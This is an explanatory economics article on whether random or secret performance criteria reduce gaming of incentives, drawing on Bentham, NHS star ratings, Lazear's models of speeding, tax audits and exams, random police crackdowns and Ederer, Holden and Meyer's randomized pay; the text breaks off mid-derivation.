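# Random and Hidden Performance Criteria as a Remedy for Gaming

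## Gaming, and the idea of not telling people what will be measured

Gaming means exploiting a reward scheme for one's own gain at the expense of what its designer wants. Exams, bonuses and hospital targets have to use some measures and leave others out, and people who know which measures count tend to work on those and neglect the rest. One proposed remedy is to choose the measures at random or keep them secret, so that neglecting any part of the work is risky. The idea goes back at least to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in 1830. The conditions under which economists expect it to succeed are fairly demanding.

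A student has ten hours to study for an exam on a two-chapter book. An hour spent on a chapter earns marks only if the exam covers that chapter. She finds chapter one slightly easier, so an hour on it is worth 10 marks, while an hour on chapter two is worth 9. The teacher lets slip that the exam will cover only chapter two. The student spends all ten hours on chapter two and none on chapter one, and scores 90.

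Economists call the teacher the principal, who sets the reward, and the student the agent, who chooses the effort and receives the reward. The principal sees the mark but not the hours. If he could see the hours, he would demand five on each chapter and the problem would disappear. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) make the same point about their own model of the remedy in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*.

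The same problem can arise without a leak. Suppose the teacher announces that each chapter will carry half the marks. An hour on chapter one now adds 5 marks and an hour on chapter two adds 4.5, so the student spends all ten hours on chapter one and gets 50 marks. She is indifferent between the chapters only when chapter one carries 9/19 of the marks, about 47%. A classmate who finds chapter two easier by the same margin is indifferent only when chapter one carries 10/19, about 53%. No single announced weighting makes both of them willing to read both chapters, and the teacher doesn't know which student is which. Economists call this hidden information, meaning something the agent knows and the principal does not.

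This is a small case of the multitask problem, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled in 1991. When two tasks compete for the same person's effort, a higher reward for one draws effort away from the other. One lesson that economists often take from it is that rewards may have to stay weak on every task, even the easily measured ones, so that people still bother with the tasks that are hard to measure. Holmström and Milgrom worked with linear contracts, under which pay equals a fixed sum plus a constant rate for each unit of each measure:

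pay = F + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are measured performance on the two tasks, and b₁ and b₂ are the rates, or weights. A scheme is transparent if the agent knows the weights for certain when choosing effort, and opaque if the agent does not know them, or does not know the rule that sets them. Ederer and colleagues add hidden information to the 1991 model by assuming two types of agent, who each find a different task easier. They prove that no transparent linear scheme gets both types to work on both tasks, even if the principal lets each agent choose from a menu of schemes.

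A real student learns more in her first hour on a chapter than in her ninth, and that alone would push her to read some of each. The restriction to linear pay also matters, because it rules out failing anyone who falls short on either chapter. Ederer and colleagues leave out non-linear rules because they can be very complex to describe and hard for agents to understand, and because the best one is difficult to find when agents have hidden information. Those are fair reasons for a modeller, but where a simple minimum on every part would work, the principal has less need of random criteria.

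Suppose the teacher instead tosses a coin on the morning of the exam to decide which chapter it covers. This changes how a student studies only if she dislikes risk. If she spends ten hours on chapter one, she gets 100 marks or zero, an average of 50. If she spends five hours on each chapter, she gets 50 or 45, an average of 47.5. A student who cares only about the average still spends all ten hours on chapter one, as she did when each chapter carried half the marks. A risk-averse student, who prefers a somewhat lower but safer mark to a gamble, splits her time and accepts an average 2.5 marks lower to avoid the chance of a zero.

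A risk-averse worker needs extra pay, called a risk premium, to accept uncertain wages. Suppose a worker's satisfaction grows with the square root of his pay. An even chance of 100 or 400 then pleases him exactly as much as a certain 225, since the square root of 225 is 15, halfway between 10 and 20. The gamble averages 250, so the risk premium is 25. An employer who makes wages unpredictable has to pay this premium or lose the worker. A school doesn't pay its pupils, so they bear the risk of an unpredictable exam without compensation, which makes exams a slightly misleading example of how well the idea would work for employers.

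Ederer and colleagues list other forms of gaming besides neglecting whatever goes unrewarded. People also exploit classification rules to improve their apparent but not their actual performance, and shift work in time to catch a temporarily high reward. For example, American law schools, which *U.S. News* ranks by a published formula, have cut their full-time intake to raise median admission scores and created make-work jobs for their own graduates to lift the employment figure. Uncertainty about the weights is meant to discourage people from concentrating their effort on one easily moved indicator. It is less clear that it would stop a school from padding all its indicators at once.

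### Bentham's candidates and England's hospitals

Bentham proposed the idea for civil service entry tests in his *Constitutional Code*, a design for the complete constitution of a state, whose first volume he published in 1830. In a passage that Ederer and colleagues quote, he aims to get learners to exert themselves as much as possible by keeping them from knowing which part of the field the test will cover, "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part." But candidates won't necessarily master every part just because any part might come up. A candidate who judges the field too wide, or the odds on any one part too low, may reasonably prepare only a small part of it and hope that part is tested.

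The best-known modern proposal came from Gwyn Bevan, a professor of management science, and Christopher Hood, a professor of government, who were writing about English hospitals. From 2001, the National Health Service (NHS) in England gave each of its trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, an annual rating of zero to three stars, based on a few "key targets" and a larger "balanced scorecard" of indicators. Officials publicly named zero-star trusts as failing, and those trusts' chief executives risked losing their jobs. Three-star trusts received public praise and more freedom to run themselves.

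*Targets, inspections, and transparency* (Bevan and Hood, 2004) reports that in the first two years managers knew only that the ratings would reflect stated government priorities, and learned no more until about a week before publication. After demands for openness, the Commission for Health Improvement, which took over the third set of ratings from the Department of Health, published its lists of targets before the ratings came out, though the year they covered had already begun. Critics wanted full specifications, including the method of calculation, before the start of each financial year. Bevan and Hood compared this to marking every speed camera with its hours of operation and the speed that triggers it. Bevan knew the system from the inside, having directed the Commission's office for information on healthcare performance until September 2003.

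They were worried partly about gaming across government, where a parliamentary committee, the Public Administration Select Committee, had found many cases of inaccurate data and gaming in response to targets. Within the NHS, the two men pointed to problems with the targets for waiting times, for patients in emergency departments and for ambulance response times. Their short article cites references for these problems instead of describing what happened. Its one vivid story is about a Soviet nail factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes, which they admit may be apocryphal. Elsewhere they have given examples of poor performance where nobody was measuring, of managers meeting targets without achieving their purpose, and of ambiguous or fabricated data.

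Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets, because the measured improvements looked too large to be entirely the result of bad data or gaming, and other forms of control had already disappointed. They proposed "to introduce more randomness in the assessment of performance, at the expense of transparency." Care homes in England already received unannounced inspections by law, and the Commission's successor was proposing random visits to the NHS. Bevan and Hood wanted to go further and make the targets themselves uncertain. They compared this to an unseen exam, where the safest approach is to study the whole syllabus. In one variant, the relative weights would be unpredictable, so the manager of the nail factory would not know whether tonnage or the number of nails would count. They thought waiting times were the obvious place to apply the idea.

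They did not want a wholly random system, because inspections with announced dates make organisations examine themselves beforehand. They also warned that too much unpredictability would produce managers with "fatalistic, lottery playing responses" and no strategy, so they asked for more randomness within a broader mix of controls. They argued by analogy, without a trial or any figures on what happened to gaming when targets were less predictable. The star ratings did not last much longer. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) dates the fifth and final set to July 2005.

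Ederer and colleagues cite evidence from American health care. Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and Satterthwaite found in 2003 that public report cards on hospitals and physicians led providers to avoid sick patients and seek out healthy ones, and that patients were worse off overall. Providers could do this because they knew more about their patients' condition than the analysts who compiled the cards. This is good evidence that published measures encourage gaming, but it doesn't show that hiding part of the formula would have prevented it.

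### A lottery, a secret, a vague rule and a late decision

People who recommend hiding performance criteria from agents often confuse several arrangements that work differently. The following schemes are all opaque because the agent has to choose effort without knowing exactly what will count.

| Arrangement | What the agent knows beforehand | What decides, and when | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw with known odds | The odds and the stakes | A lottery that the designer has promised to run | Random tax audit |
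| Fixed rule under secrecy | That a rule exists, and perhaps its broad aims | A rule already in force | A search engine's ranking rule |
| Vague standard | The wording | A judge, when a case comes up | A duty to drive at a "reasonable" speed |
| Choice after the results | The possible pay rules, or only that there is a bonus | The principal, having seen the results | A bonus set by a manager |

Everything about a random audit can be public except who will be audited. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, an economic analysis of when to announce a check, stresses that taxpayers know the audit odds and the fines in advance and weigh them before they cheat, so the tax authority deceives no one. If the draw is fair, taxpayers can't use last year's audits to predict this year's.

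A search engine's ranking rule can be leaked because it already exists, and anyone who can submit many pages and see where they rank can begin to infer it. Ederer and colleagues report that Google responded to retailers' manipulation of its search results by becoming more secretive, while many retailers were asking for more openness.

A vague standard leaves the agent uncertain about another person's judgment rather than about a hidden formula, and precedents gradually narrow that uncertainty. A driver who must go at a reasonable speed has to think about what the duty is for, while one who faces a limit of 30 miles an hour knows that 30 is allowed and 31 is not. David Weisbach argued in 2000 that vagueness can reduce the gaming of tax rules, and Robert Scott and George Triantis argued in 2006 that vague standards in contracts can push parties to honour the spirit of the agreement.

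A manager who sets bonuses at the end of the year decides what counts after the work is done. In the strict form, which economists call ex post discretion, the principal announces two or more pay rules in advance and picks one after seeing the results. Everyday bonuses are usually looser. Employees have to guess what the manager will choose, and the manager has room to play favourites or to pick whichever rule is cheapest.

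In practice, the distinction between random and secret criteria is blurred. Bevan and Hood wrote of randomness, but the precedent they praised, the first two years of star ratings, involved no lottery. Managers knew officials' priorities roughly but not the details. An unseen exam can also be either random or secret. A teacher might draw the questions from a hat, or write the paper a month ahead and lock it in a drawer. The two feel the same to a student with no idea what will be asked, but a student with ten years of past papers and a sense of the teacher's favourite topics has a better chance of guessing the questions the teacher wrote.

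### The two premises

The case for the remedy depends on two claims, either of which can be false. The first is that an agent who doesn't know what will be measured will work on everything. The second is that the benefit of this broader effort outweighs the harm from the uncertainty.

Random or hidden criteria can fail to make people spread their effort across everything that might be measured. This happens when people don't mind risk, like a student who crams chapter one and hopes the test covers it. It also happens when the chance of a check on any one item is so small that covering nothing becomes the sensible choice, which is central to Lazear's argument for sometimes announcing what will be tested. Bevan and Hood feared a third possibility, that managers would become fatalistic. Without much calculation, people who can't see how their work affects their rating may stop trying to improve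 the rating through their work.

The second claim is harder to judge, because the principal must pay a risk premium even when a lottery works. Ederer and colleagues studied a lottery over which of two tasks will pay more, and showed that for any such lottery there is a transparent contract that induces the same total effort with less risk for the agent. The risk premium therefore pays only for effort balance, meaning how evenly the agent divides effort across the tasks. Balance is worth paying for only in some settings. A teacher who knew which chapter each student found easier could set each student's weights to match, and would not need to toss a coin. And if one chapter learned thoroughly serves the teacher almost as well as two half-learned, it is better to let each student specialise.

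## Whether to announce what will be tested

A student who thinks that no single topic is likely to be tested may study none of them, and the teacher would then do better to announce what the exam will cover. Lazear built a model to work out when announcing is better. He begins with speeding drivers, because the arithmetic is simpler, and then applies the same reasoning to tax returns and exams.

### Police on a road

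A road is Z miles long, and G police officers each watch one mile of it. A driver gains V for every mile on which he speeds and pays a fine of K whenever an officer catches him. If the officers hide at random, the chance of meeting one on any mile is G/Z, so the expected fine for speeding is KG/Z per mile. Because this is the same for every mile, the driver speeds along the whole road if V is larger than KG/Z and keeps to the limit throughout if V is smaller.

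If the police publish their positions, a driver slows down on the G watched miles, as long as the fine exceeds his gain from speeding, and speeds on the other Z − G miles.

Suppose the road is 100 miles long, with ten officers and a fine of $200. If the officers are hidden, the expected fine is $20 a mile. A driver who values speeding at $10 a mile then obeys the limit everywhere, but would speed on 90 miles if the positions were published. A driver who values speeding at $30 a mile speeds on all 100 miles when the officers are hidden, but obeys the limit on ten if their positions are published. So publishing the positions reduces speeding more than hiding them when V is between $20 and $200, or in general when KG/Z < V < K. Above $200, neither policy has an effect.

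Hidden patrols deter speeding either everywhere or nowhere. The $10 driver speeds everywhere if there are four hidden officers, because the expected fine is then $8, and nowhere if there are six. Lazear notes that there is never a reason to hire more than VZ/K hidden officers, which is five here. But a force slightly smaller than that deters no speeding, while four officers in published positions would prevent it on four miles.

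For the $30 driver, the police can do better than either policy by announcing that the ten officers are hiding somewhere on a particular 66-mile stretch. The expected fine there is $200 × 10/66, or $30.30 a mile, so he obeys on all 66 miles. On the July 4 weekend of 2004, the California Highway Patrol similarly announced on television that it would focus its search for drunk drivers on the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and Nevada. Full secrecy and exact announcement are the two ends of a range, and the police have to choose how long a stretch to announce.

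### Audits that raise money without deterring anyone

Tax returns fit the same model. Z is now the number of items on the return, V is the tax due on each, and G is the number of items the authority can audit. K is what the taxpayer pays on an item where he is caught cheating, including the tax he owed. Take a return with 20 items, $100 due on each, a penalty of $300 and four audits. If the audits are secret, the expected penalty is $60 an item, less than the tax due, so the taxpayer cheats on everything. The auditors catch him on four items and collect $1,200. If the authority announces which four items it will check, he reports those honestly, cheats on the other 16, and pays $400.

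Secrecy deters nobody here, but it brings in three times as much money. With eight audits the expected penalty rises to $120, so the taxpayer is honest and pays the full $2,000, compared with $800 if the authority announces the eight items. An authority that only wants revenue therefore prefers secrecy whether it has many auditors or few, while one that wants honest returns should announce its checks when auditors are scarce. Lazear mentions that some very small towns set their speed limits too low to collect fines from visitors. A principal who profits when agents fail has a reason to hide the criteria even if hiding them doesn't increase effort.

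### How much of the syllabus to open

In the exam version, a teacher sets m questions from a syllabus of n items. Learning an item takes the student effort V, and failing to answer a question gives her a loss of K, for example through a lower chance of getting into a good college. The teacher announces which items may be tested, and these make up a share q of the syllabus. If q = m/n, the student knows every question in advance, and if q = 1, she learns nothing from the announcement.

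An open item comes up with probability m/(qn), so the expected penalty for not knowing it is

X = Km/(qn)

The student learns the open items that cost her less than X and ignores the rest. X multiplied by the number of open items, qn, always equals Km. The teacher therefore has a fixed amount of threat to distribute, and q only determines how many items she spreads it over.

Lazear judges the outcome by what he calls social damage. If society values a student's knowing an item at γ, each item she leaves unlearned wastes γ minus the effort that learning it would have taken. The average damage per item under an expected penalty X is

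S(X) = ∫ (γ − V) j(V) dV, taken over all costs V above X

where j(V) describes how common each level of cost is. A threat of X reduces the damage on an open item by S(0) − S(X), and the teacher can afford to threaten Km/X items. Her total gain is therefore

Km × [S(0) − S(X)] / X

Since Km is fixed, she should pick the X that gives the largest reduction in damage per unit of threat.

Whether the teacher should announce the questions depends on the shape of S. If S is concave, each increase in the threat on an item does more good than the last, because most items are hard and a small threat persuades almost nobody. She should then concentrate the threat on as few items as possible by announcing the questions. If S is convex, the first increase does the most good, because many items are easy and a small threat is enough. She should then spread the threat over the whole syllabus by revealing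 nothing.

In many subjects a few items are easy, a few are very hard and most are somewhere in the middle. A small threat then achieves little, a moderate one achieves a lot, and a larger one adds little more. S is concave at first and convex later, and the best policy is to tell students which part of the syllabus the questions will come from. Suppose each item takes 0.25 units of effort to learn, the penalty for not knowing a tested item is 0.5 units, and the exam has ten questions on a syllabus of 100 items. A student who knows the questions learns those ten items. A student who is told nothing about the questions learns none, because the expected penalty for skipping an item is only 0.05. If the teacher says that the questions will come from a list of 19 items, the expected penalty for skipping each one rises to 0.26, and the student learns all 19.

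Lazear's own example also has 100 items, ten questions and a penalty of 0.5, but the learning cost V varies between 0 and 1, and each item is worth 2 to society. In one case high costs are more common, with density 2V, so the share of items that cost less than X is X². In the other, low costs are more common, with density 2 − 2V, and the share is 2X − X². He presents the results as graphs of damage, but the same formulas give the number of items an average student learns. The table adds a case with evenly spread costs.

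| Items open to testing | Expected penalty per open item | Items learned, mostly high costs | Items learned, evenly spread costs | Items learned, mostly low costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (questions announced) | 0.50 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 100 (nothing announced) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | 9.75 |

When high costs predominate, announcing the questions raises learning from a quarter of an item to two and a half items. When low costs predominate, keeping the questions secret produces 30% more learning than announcing them. The average student learns less than a tenth of the syllabus under every arrangement, because ten questions at 0.5 each are a weak incentive to learn so much material.

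When the effort of learning each item is evenly spread, the student learns five items whatever the teacher does. Secrecy is still slightly better, because she then learns the five easiest items on the whole syllabus, for a total effort of about 0.13, instead of the five easiest of ten, for a total effort of 1.25.

A school that chose between the two policies by comparing exam marks would always announce the questions, even when that does harm. Lazear points out that announcing always raises average scores, partly because it gets people to study who otherwise wouldn't. In the low-cost case, a student who knows the questions gets 7.5 out of ten, while a student who doesn't gets about one out of ten, although she has learned more.

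### Hard material, easy material, and mixed classes

Lazear concludes that teachers should tell students who find learning hard exactly what will be tested, but not students who find it easy. He thinks schools already do this. Primary school children know which ten words will be in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the reading list or the general subject. Tests are also less predictable in honours classes than in remedial ones. The same rule applies to topics. A teacher who wants the class to learn the hardest part of the course has to say that it will probably be on the exam, but can be vaguer about the easy parts. The rule applies to teachers too. Those who would cover most of the material without any reward need only a light, unpredictable check, while those who would cover little need a well-defined test.

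*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006), the published version of the model, also concludes that incentives should be concentrated on people for whom acting is difficult. The classroom examples are only weak evidence for this, since a teacher might give seven-year-olds a word list simply because they can't yet plan their own revision.

Real classes are also mixed, and a teacher normally sets one exam. Suppose half the class are the example's high-cost (weak) students and half are its low-cost (strong) ones. Costs are then evenly spread across the whole class, so students learn five items on average under every policy, and the teacher's choice changes only who learns them. If she announces the questions, the strong students learn 7.5 items and the weak ones 2.5. If she keeps them secret, the strong students learn 9.75 and the weak ones almost nothing. Choosing between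 these outcomes requires a view about fairness, which the model doesn't supply.

Lazear applied the argument to No Child Left Behind, President George W. Bush's school reform, which punished schools whose pupils did badly in tests. Good schools were in no danger of failing, so the tests put pressure only on bad ones. He thought this was roughly right, since pupils in failing schools probably have higher learning costs and need a predictable test. I worry mainly that this advice is less safe for a whole school career than for a single exam. He accepts that algebra makes calculus easier, but he leaves such links out of the model. Children who learn only the announced items each year may find the next year's material harder, which would then seem to justify another narrow test.

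The case for announcing also depends on the stakes being too low. If a school could set its teachers' penalties freely, Lazear's solution would be to open the whole syllabus to testing and set the penalty at K = γn/m, so that the expected penalty on every item equals its value to society. In the example, K would be 20, forty times higher, and teachers would cover everything worth covering. Announcing is therefore a fallback for a principal who can't raise the penalty, perhaps because a union agreement limits it. But Lazear adds that higher stakes give everyone more reason to find out what is on the test. If a school raises K, its secret exam may therefore become known in advance.

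### What the model leaves out

Ederer and colleagues' case for uncertain criteria starts from hidden information, but Lazear's doesn't need it. In his simplest version everyone knows V, and hidden patrols still do better than announced ones when there are enough officers. In the exam version the teacher can't see who finds what difficult, but she knows the distribution of learning costs, and she needs to know it quite accurately. When every item costs 0.25, a student given a list of 19 items learns all 19, but a student given 21 learns none, because the expected penalty for not learning an item has dropped to 0.24. With a realistic spread of costs, learning would fall more gradually, but a teacher who overestimates her students will still put too much of the syllabus on the list and get very little work from them.

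Lazear's argument doesn't depend on risk aversion either. The coin-toss exam worked only on students who disliked risk, because their total hours were fixed. Lazear's student decides how much work to do in total, so the threat of being tested motivates her even if she cares only about her average outcome.

Adding risk aversion to the simplest case changes less than one might expect, because a driver who speeds for all 100 miles is certain to pass all ten officers and pay $2,000, and a driver who never speeds is certain to pay nothing. Someone who drives only one mile has a one in ten chance of losing $200 if he speeds, and if he dislikes risk he may slow down even though speeding is worth a little more than $20 to him. Hidden patrols therefore probably deter speeding on short trips somewhat more than the formula implies.

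Lazear also assumes that learning one item doesn't make another easier or harder to learn. He names two ways in which this is false. Students get tired, so the fiftieth item is harder than the first, which makes it less realistic to threaten to test them on the whole syllabus. But mastering the basics makes later items easier, which favours making more of the syllabus eligible for testing.

He also treats all items as equally easy to test, which sets aside the multitask worry about work that is hard to measure. He defends this by arguing that critics of school tests mostly complain about material that examiners could test but don't. His example, borrowed from Daniel Koretz of Harvard, is a test that always asked about regular polygons and never about irregular ones. This defence seems fair for arithmetic and reading, but it would be much weaker for hospitals, where some of the most important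 parts of care are hard to measure.

Lazear's basic model fixes the number of questions, but examiners can usually write more. When Lazear lets the teacher buy extra questions, she should use them to widen the range of items that might be tested. In the intermediate cases, the expected penalty for not knowing each of those items stays the same. The case for keeping the questions secret is therefore stronger when extra questions cost less, though secrecy makes no difference once the exam covers every item. If each item costs the student 0.25 to learn and the penalty for missing a question is 0.5, an exam of 51 questions on 100 items gets the student to learn everything without any announcement, while an exam of ten gets the student to learn nothing.

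### Random crackdowns

A principal with too few checks can also choose an arbitrary group, tell its members they are the target, and concentrate the checks on them. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows when this reduces crime, even though the group's members are no more likely than anyone else to offend.

In a simple example, the police can check 50 of 100 citizens. Half of the citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. The police can't tell the two kinds apart. If they check at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, which isn't enough to deter anyone, so there are 50 crimes. But if half of each kind have brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else, the 25 brown-eyed would-be criminals are deterred and the number of crimes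 falls to 25.

In the general model, a citizen commits a crime if the benefit to him exceeds the probability of a check times the penalty. The best way to allocate checks depends on the curve of the crime rate against the probability of a check. If the curve is convex, so that each extra check deters fewer people than the last, the police should check everyone at the same rate. If part of the curve bulges upward, they can do better by splitting the population into a heavily checked group and a lightly checked one. The average crime rate then lies on the straight line between two points on the curve, below the bulge. A third group can't bring the average any lower. Even where the curve bulges, equal treatment is best if the police have very few officers or a great many.

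A teacher can improve on announcing part of a syllabus by keeping some chance of questions on the rest. Eeckhout and colleagues object that Lazear allows no checks outside the announced part, which is usually wasteful. Suppose half of 100 items cost 0.01 to learn and half cost 0.24, with ten questions and a penalty of 0.5 as before. If the exam is fully secret, the student learns the 50 easy items. If the teacher announces the questions, she learns only those ten. The teacher could instead pick 16 items at random and say that eight questions will come from that list and the other two could be about anything else. The student then learns all 16 items on the list and the 42 or so easy items outside it, for a total of about 58. Many teachers do something like this when they hint at what is likely to come up without ruling anything out.

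People have to know which group they are in, or the heavier checking can't affect what they do. They must also be unable to switch groups, as with eye colour. So a crackdown uses randomness in nearly the opposite way from Bevan and Hood's proposal for hospitals. The police may pick the target at random, but they announce it before anyone acts. A crackdown is also unfair to honest people with brown eyes, who put up with all the checks.

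### Announced radar controls in Belgium

Eeckhout and colleagues applied the theory to police records from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, covering about 6.5 million vehicles between 2000 and mid-2003. The police announced radar controls on the radio, on the internet, and in newspapers, shops and restaurants. Each announcement named a section of motorway and a window of about six hours, but not the direction of traffic or the exact spot, and the police usually hid the machine. They fixed the schedule at least a month ahead and rotated it fairly mechanically. They also ran some unannounced controls.

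A driver on an announced section had roughly a 20 to 25% chance of passing a working radar, compared with 1 or 2% at other times. After adjusting for traffic, time of day and season, Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that an announcement reduced the share of drivers speeding by 5 to 15.5% on one of the two main motorways and by 8 to 10% on the other. On a short road to the port of Ghent, the estimated reduction was smaller, and the true effect could easily have been zero.

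These effects are small for such a large change in risk. On one of the main motorways, the announcement raised the chance of a check more than twentyfold, but on the lower estimate the share of drivers speeding fell only from 3% to about 2.85%. Perhaps many drivers never heard the announcements, or perhaps most people who drive that fast on a motorway would need a much larger threat to slow down.

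The police had a fixed budget for processing tickets, which rose from about 34,000 tickets in 2000 to 78,000 in 2002 for reasons unrelated to speeding. According to the theory, police with more resources should announce more controls without changing how intensively they check. Announced controls rose from 66 to 337, and on the main north–south motorway the chance of a check during one stayed at about a quarter. The chance of a check on unannounced days there rose from 1.1% to 2.4%, which fits the theory less well, although both figures are tiny.

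None of this shows that announcing checks worked better than spreading the same checks evenly and secretly, which the Belgian police never tried. The theory requires a bulge in the curve, but the records show only two points on it, and they could not show more if the police were following the theory. The ticket budget may also explain the announcements. Drivers slow down when they expect a radar, so each check on an announced road produces fewer tickets, and the budget covers more checks. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that under such a limit, crackdowns can be the best policy even when the curve has no bulge.

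They also estimate that 10,000 extra tickets would deter about 4,000 speeders, at a cost of $5,670 in processing and lost time. Given published estimates of how speed affects deaths, this implies that the police were spending about $6.8 million per life saved, which is within the range of values economists commonly put on a life. But the estimate of 4,000 is uncertain. If the tickets deterred 12,000 speeders, near the top of their range, the cost per life saved would fall to $2.9 million, which would suggest that the province should have been writing more tickets.

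Criminologists usually explain crackdowns differently, as a bluff that leaves people overestimating the risk after the police have gone. Belgian drivers did not slow down on other roads while an announcement was in force, which they should have done if they had become more alert in general. This suggests they were responding to the particular risk the police had told them about.

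## Paying at random for one task or the other

Lazear's teacher kept the questions secret because she could test only a few items. Ederer and colleagues show that uncertainty can help even a principal who can measure and reward everything. In their model, the only difficulty is that the agent knows which task is easier and the principal doesn't. The principal can't get every agent to work on both tasks by announcing pay rates, but can do so by tossing a coin to decide which task earns more, as long as the agents dislike risk enough.

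### The job, the agent and the employer

Suppose an employer hires a sales representative to win new customers and keep existing ones. Half of the applicants are like Anna, who finds winning customers easier, and half are like Ben, who finds keeping them easier. The applicants know which kind they are, but the employer can't tell. Effort costs each of them

cost = ½ × (easy + λ × hard)²

Here "easy" is the effort a person puts into the task they find easier, and "hard" is the effort they put into the other. λ is how many times as tiring the hard task is. If λ is 1.2, an hour spent keeping customers tires Anna as much as 1.2 hours spent winning them. The sum in brackets is her aggregate effort. Because the cost depends on the square of this sum, each extra unit of work adds more to the cost than the last. An extra unit of the easy task adds an amount equal to her aggregate effort, and an extra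 unit of the hard task adds λ times that.

The formula implies that Anna gets tired of work in general and never of one task in particular. In economists' terms, the two efforts are perfect substitutes, which makes neglecting one task as tempting as it could be.

The employer sees a result for each task, equal to the agent's effort on it plus luck, and can pay for both results. Because of the luck, he can't work out her effort exactly. Luck also makes pay riskier, but it doesn't change how much effort the agents choose under announced linear rates or the coin toss described below, so the figures for those schemes leave it out.

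In the model, Anna and Ben have the same level of risk aversion, r. If one unit of money is $10,000, someone with an r of 4 would accept about $1,690 for certain instead of an even chance of $10,000 or nothing. Someone with an r of 1 would want about $3,800, and someone with an r of 0.4 about $4,500. A risk-neutral person, whose r is zero, would want the average of $5,000.

The employer's benefit, before he pays anyone, is

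benefit = (δ × smaller effort + larger effort) / (δ + 1)

where δ is at least 1 and measures how much he cares about balance. If δ is 1, he cares only about the total. If δ is 3, efforts of 6 and 2 are worth 3 to him, while efforts of 4 and 4 are worth 4. An even split is best for employer and agent together when δ is greater than λ. He can't simply pay for the benefit itself, because the model assumes that nobody could verify it well enough to enforce a contract.

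Ederer and colleagues also assume that the employer can't divide the job between two people because coordinating them would be too difficult. Many sales departments do divide it, with one team winning customers and another looking after them. If these departments can get people to reveal what they are good at, they don't need to pay at random for one task or the other.

### Why announced rates fail

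Suppose the employer announces the same rate for both results, say 0.455 per unit. Anna earns 0.455 from an extra unit of either task, but she finds the hard one 1.2 times as burdensome. She therefore puts 0.455 of effort into winning customers and none into keeping them. Ben does the reverse. Raising or lowering the rate changes how much effort they make, but neither works on the task they find harder.

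If the employer knew he had hired Anna, he could pay 1.2 times as much for her hard task, for example 0.455 for winning customers and 0.545 for keeping them. Pay would then exactly offset the difference in difficulty, and Anna would be indifferent to how she divided her work. The model assumes that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers, so she puts 0.207 into each task. This assumption favours announced schemes, since in practice Anna might just as well do only the easy task.

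The employer doesn't know whom he has hired, but he could offer a choice of two contracts. Contract A is designed for Anna. Contract B, designed for Ben, pays 0.545 for winning customers and 0.455 for keeping them. After subtracting the cost of her effort, Anna is left with 0.103 under contract A. Under contract B, she can put 0.545 of effort into winning customers, ignore the existing ones, and be left with 0.149. So she chooses Ben's contract, and Ben chooses hers for the same reason.

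The employer might try to fix this by adding a fixed sum of 0.05 to contract A, which is enough to make Anna prefer it. But Ben already preferred contract A, so he signs it, puts all his effort into keeping customers, and collects the bonus as well.

No other choice of rates and fixed sums helps. An agent works on both tasks only if the hard one pays exactly λ times as much as the easy one, so any menu that worked for both would need a contract like A and a contract like B. Contract A is always worth more to Ben than to Anna, because it pays its higher rate for the task that he finds easy. Contract B is likewise always worth more to Anna than to Ben. If Anna prefers A to B, then

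A to Ben > A to Anna ≥ B to Anna > B to Ben

and Ben prefers A too. Ederer and colleagues call this result Lemma 2: no menu of announced linear contracts gets both types to put effort into both tasks.

An announced scheme can get balanced work from at most one of the two workers. If the employer offers everyone contract B, Ben puts 0.207 into each task, while Anna puts 0.545 into winning customers and nothing into keeping them. Anna is also better off than Ben by 0.045, so if the fixed sum is just enough for Ben to take the job, the employer is overpaying her.

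Even Ben balances his effort only if the pay ratio exactly matches how much more tiring he finds the hard task. If the employer pays 1.2 times as much for that task, Ben drops it entirely when he finds it 1.21 times as tiring as the other, and does nothing else when he finds it 1.19 times as tiring. No one running a sales team knows that ratio exactly.

### Tossing a coin

Now suppose the employer promises that a fair coin will decide which result earns more. One result will earn a rate β and the other only k times β, where k is a number between −1 and 1:

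heads: pay = F + β × (result 1) + kβ × (result 2)

tails: pay = F + β × (result 2) + kβ × (result 1)

F is again the fixed sum. Ederer and colleagues call this scheme ex ante randomization, meaning that the employer commits to the lottery before anyone works. Anna knows both pay rules and the odds, but not how the coin will fall. If k is 1, the rules are identical and the coin doesn't matter. If k is 0, the coin determines which one task earns anything.

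Economists who run experiments often pay people for one task chosen at random. In a 2014 version of their paper, Ederer and colleagues quote the instructions that Healy and Pate gave to subjects in a 2011 experiment. The subjects did four tasks, and a random draw then determined which one they would be paid for. This encourages people to concentrate on every task, while the experimenters pay for only one.

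Suppose β = 1, k = 0, r = 4 and λ = 1.2, and Anna's aggregate effort is 0.455. If she spends it all on winning customers, she is paid either 0.455 or nothing, depending on the coin toss. Her average pay is 0.227, but because she is risk-averse, she values the gamble at only 0.136. If she divides her effort evenly, with 0.207 on each task, she is paid 0.207 whichever way the coin falls. Both options are equally tiring, so she prefers to divide her effort.

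Ederer and colleagues call this effect self-insurance because Anna protects herself against the coin toss by balancing her effort. The more unevenly she works, the more her pay depends on the toss. Ben makes the same calculation with the tasks reversed, so the employer can use one lottery for both without finding out who is who.

But Anna doesn't insure herself fully. If she starts from an even split and moves a little effort to the easy task, her average pay rises and the small risk this adds barely matters to her. Her best choice of effort is 0.231 on the easy task and 0.186 on the hard one. Her pay then averages 0.209, which is worth 0.208 to her because of the risk, slightly more than the 0.207 she would get for certain from an even split.

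### The two equations

Two equations determine her choice as long as she does some of each task. The total comes from

easy + λ × hard = β(1 + k) / (1 + λ)

To see why, suppose that Anna does one more unit of each task. One unit will earn β and the other kβ, so her pay rises by β(1 + k) whichever way the coin lands. The extra work costs her (1 + λ) times her aggregate effort. She stops when the gain equals the cost. Her dislike of risk doesn't appear in the equation, because the gain is certain.

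The division of the effort comes from

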